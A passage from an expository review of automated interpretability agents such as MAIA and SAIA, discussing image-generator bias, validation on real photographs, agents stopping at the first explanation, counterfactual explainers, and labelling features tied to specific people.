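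Li and colleagues tested how much a skew in the generated pictures matters, using a tie classifier that relied on men. They rewrote the prompts to vary the share of men in the pictures from 0 to 100 percent. SAIA found the reliance every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator favoured men. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one classifier, and SAIA's instructions tell it to consider gender. SAIA did less well on the classifiers with unusual pairings, which Li and colleagues attribute to assumptions built into the language model and the generator.

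In another test, the researchers replaced half of the prompts with blank ones, and SAIA noticed the problem in 80 percent of the affected trials. But the unrelated pictures that blank prompts produce are easier to notice than a plate on every car, which looks normal.

Li and colleagues also checked five of SAIA's findings on real photographs. The table shows how much higher the average score was when the attribute was present. CLIP's scores are similarities and YOLOv8's are detection scores, so the two scales differ:

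| Model and object | Generated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.21 | 0.42 |

The direction is the same in all five cases, but the size differs by a factor of two or more in four of them. The real photographs aren't edited pairs, so other differences may contribute. For example, SAIA found that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, but people on a crosswalk may also be closer to the camera.

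The image generator can also affect an agent's measured performance. When Rott Shaham and colleagues gave MAIA a newer generator, DALL-E 3, the average activation of ResNet-152 neurons on images that fitted MAIA's labels rose from 3.56 to 4.64. They attribute this to the better tool, but DALL-E 3 also generated the evaluation images, so some of the gain may come from MAIA having learned how the neurons respond to DALL-E 3's images.

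### Stopping at the first description that fits

Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA sometimes stops testing too early. In one case, it generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more than any of the top-activating photographs did. It then gave the neuron a label specific to that picture without running any more tests.

Li and colleagues measured a related problem with ten further classifiers that each rely on two attributes. Five need both attributes, such as a wooden bench on a beach. The other five need only one of the two. The table counts the classifiers for which each agent found neither, one or both:

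| Classifier needs | Agent | Neither | One | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes | MAIA | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Both attributes | SAIA | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Either attribute | MAIA | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Either attribute | SAIA | 3 | 1 | 1 |

SAIA's self-check helped a lot when the classifier needed both attributes. When either attribute was enough, each agent found neither in three of the five cases. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents stopped after finding the first attribute, but that doesn't explain the cases where they found none. Each attribute may be hard to find because the other keeps the score high, as with a feature that responds to either a plate or a maker's badge.

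One way to avoid stopping early is to force each new edit to differ from the last. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) does this without a language model. Its program changes an image step by step to lower a classifier's score, using a diffusion model to keep the result natural. Once the classifier's decision flips, the program starts again from the original image and leaves alone whatever it changed the first time. In the paper's illustration, the first edit removes a bow tie, so the second keeps the bow tie and removes a hat.

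The same search could lower a feature's activation instead of a classifier's score. It might find a cue no one had thought to name, although a person would still have to interpret the edit. For the plate-or-badge feature, the first edit would have to remove both the plate and the badge. The search can also miss a cue if the diffusion model can't generate the image without that cue. Bender and colleagues argue that a crude edit that shows what the classifier uses is more valuable than a realistic one that doesn't.

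### Real people

Agents may have particular trouble with features that respond to one person. Commercial language models and image services often refuse to name real people in photographs or edit pictures of them. An agent built on them might label a feature for a particular woman "smiling woman", as would a human annotator who didn't recognise her. None of these studies measured how often this happens. None of the 85 artificial neurons or 130 artificial classifiers involves a specific person, so the agents' scores don't show how well they would label such features.

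An agent may not need a person's name to test whether a feature responds to them. The researcher could give it photographs marked "person 17" and "person 18", along with a face-swapping tool and a separate face recogniser to check each swap. A locally run image editor would also avoid a commercial service's restrictions. The researcher could test whether an agent with these tools finds the right answer by giving it an artificial neuron that uses a face recogniser to respond to only one person.
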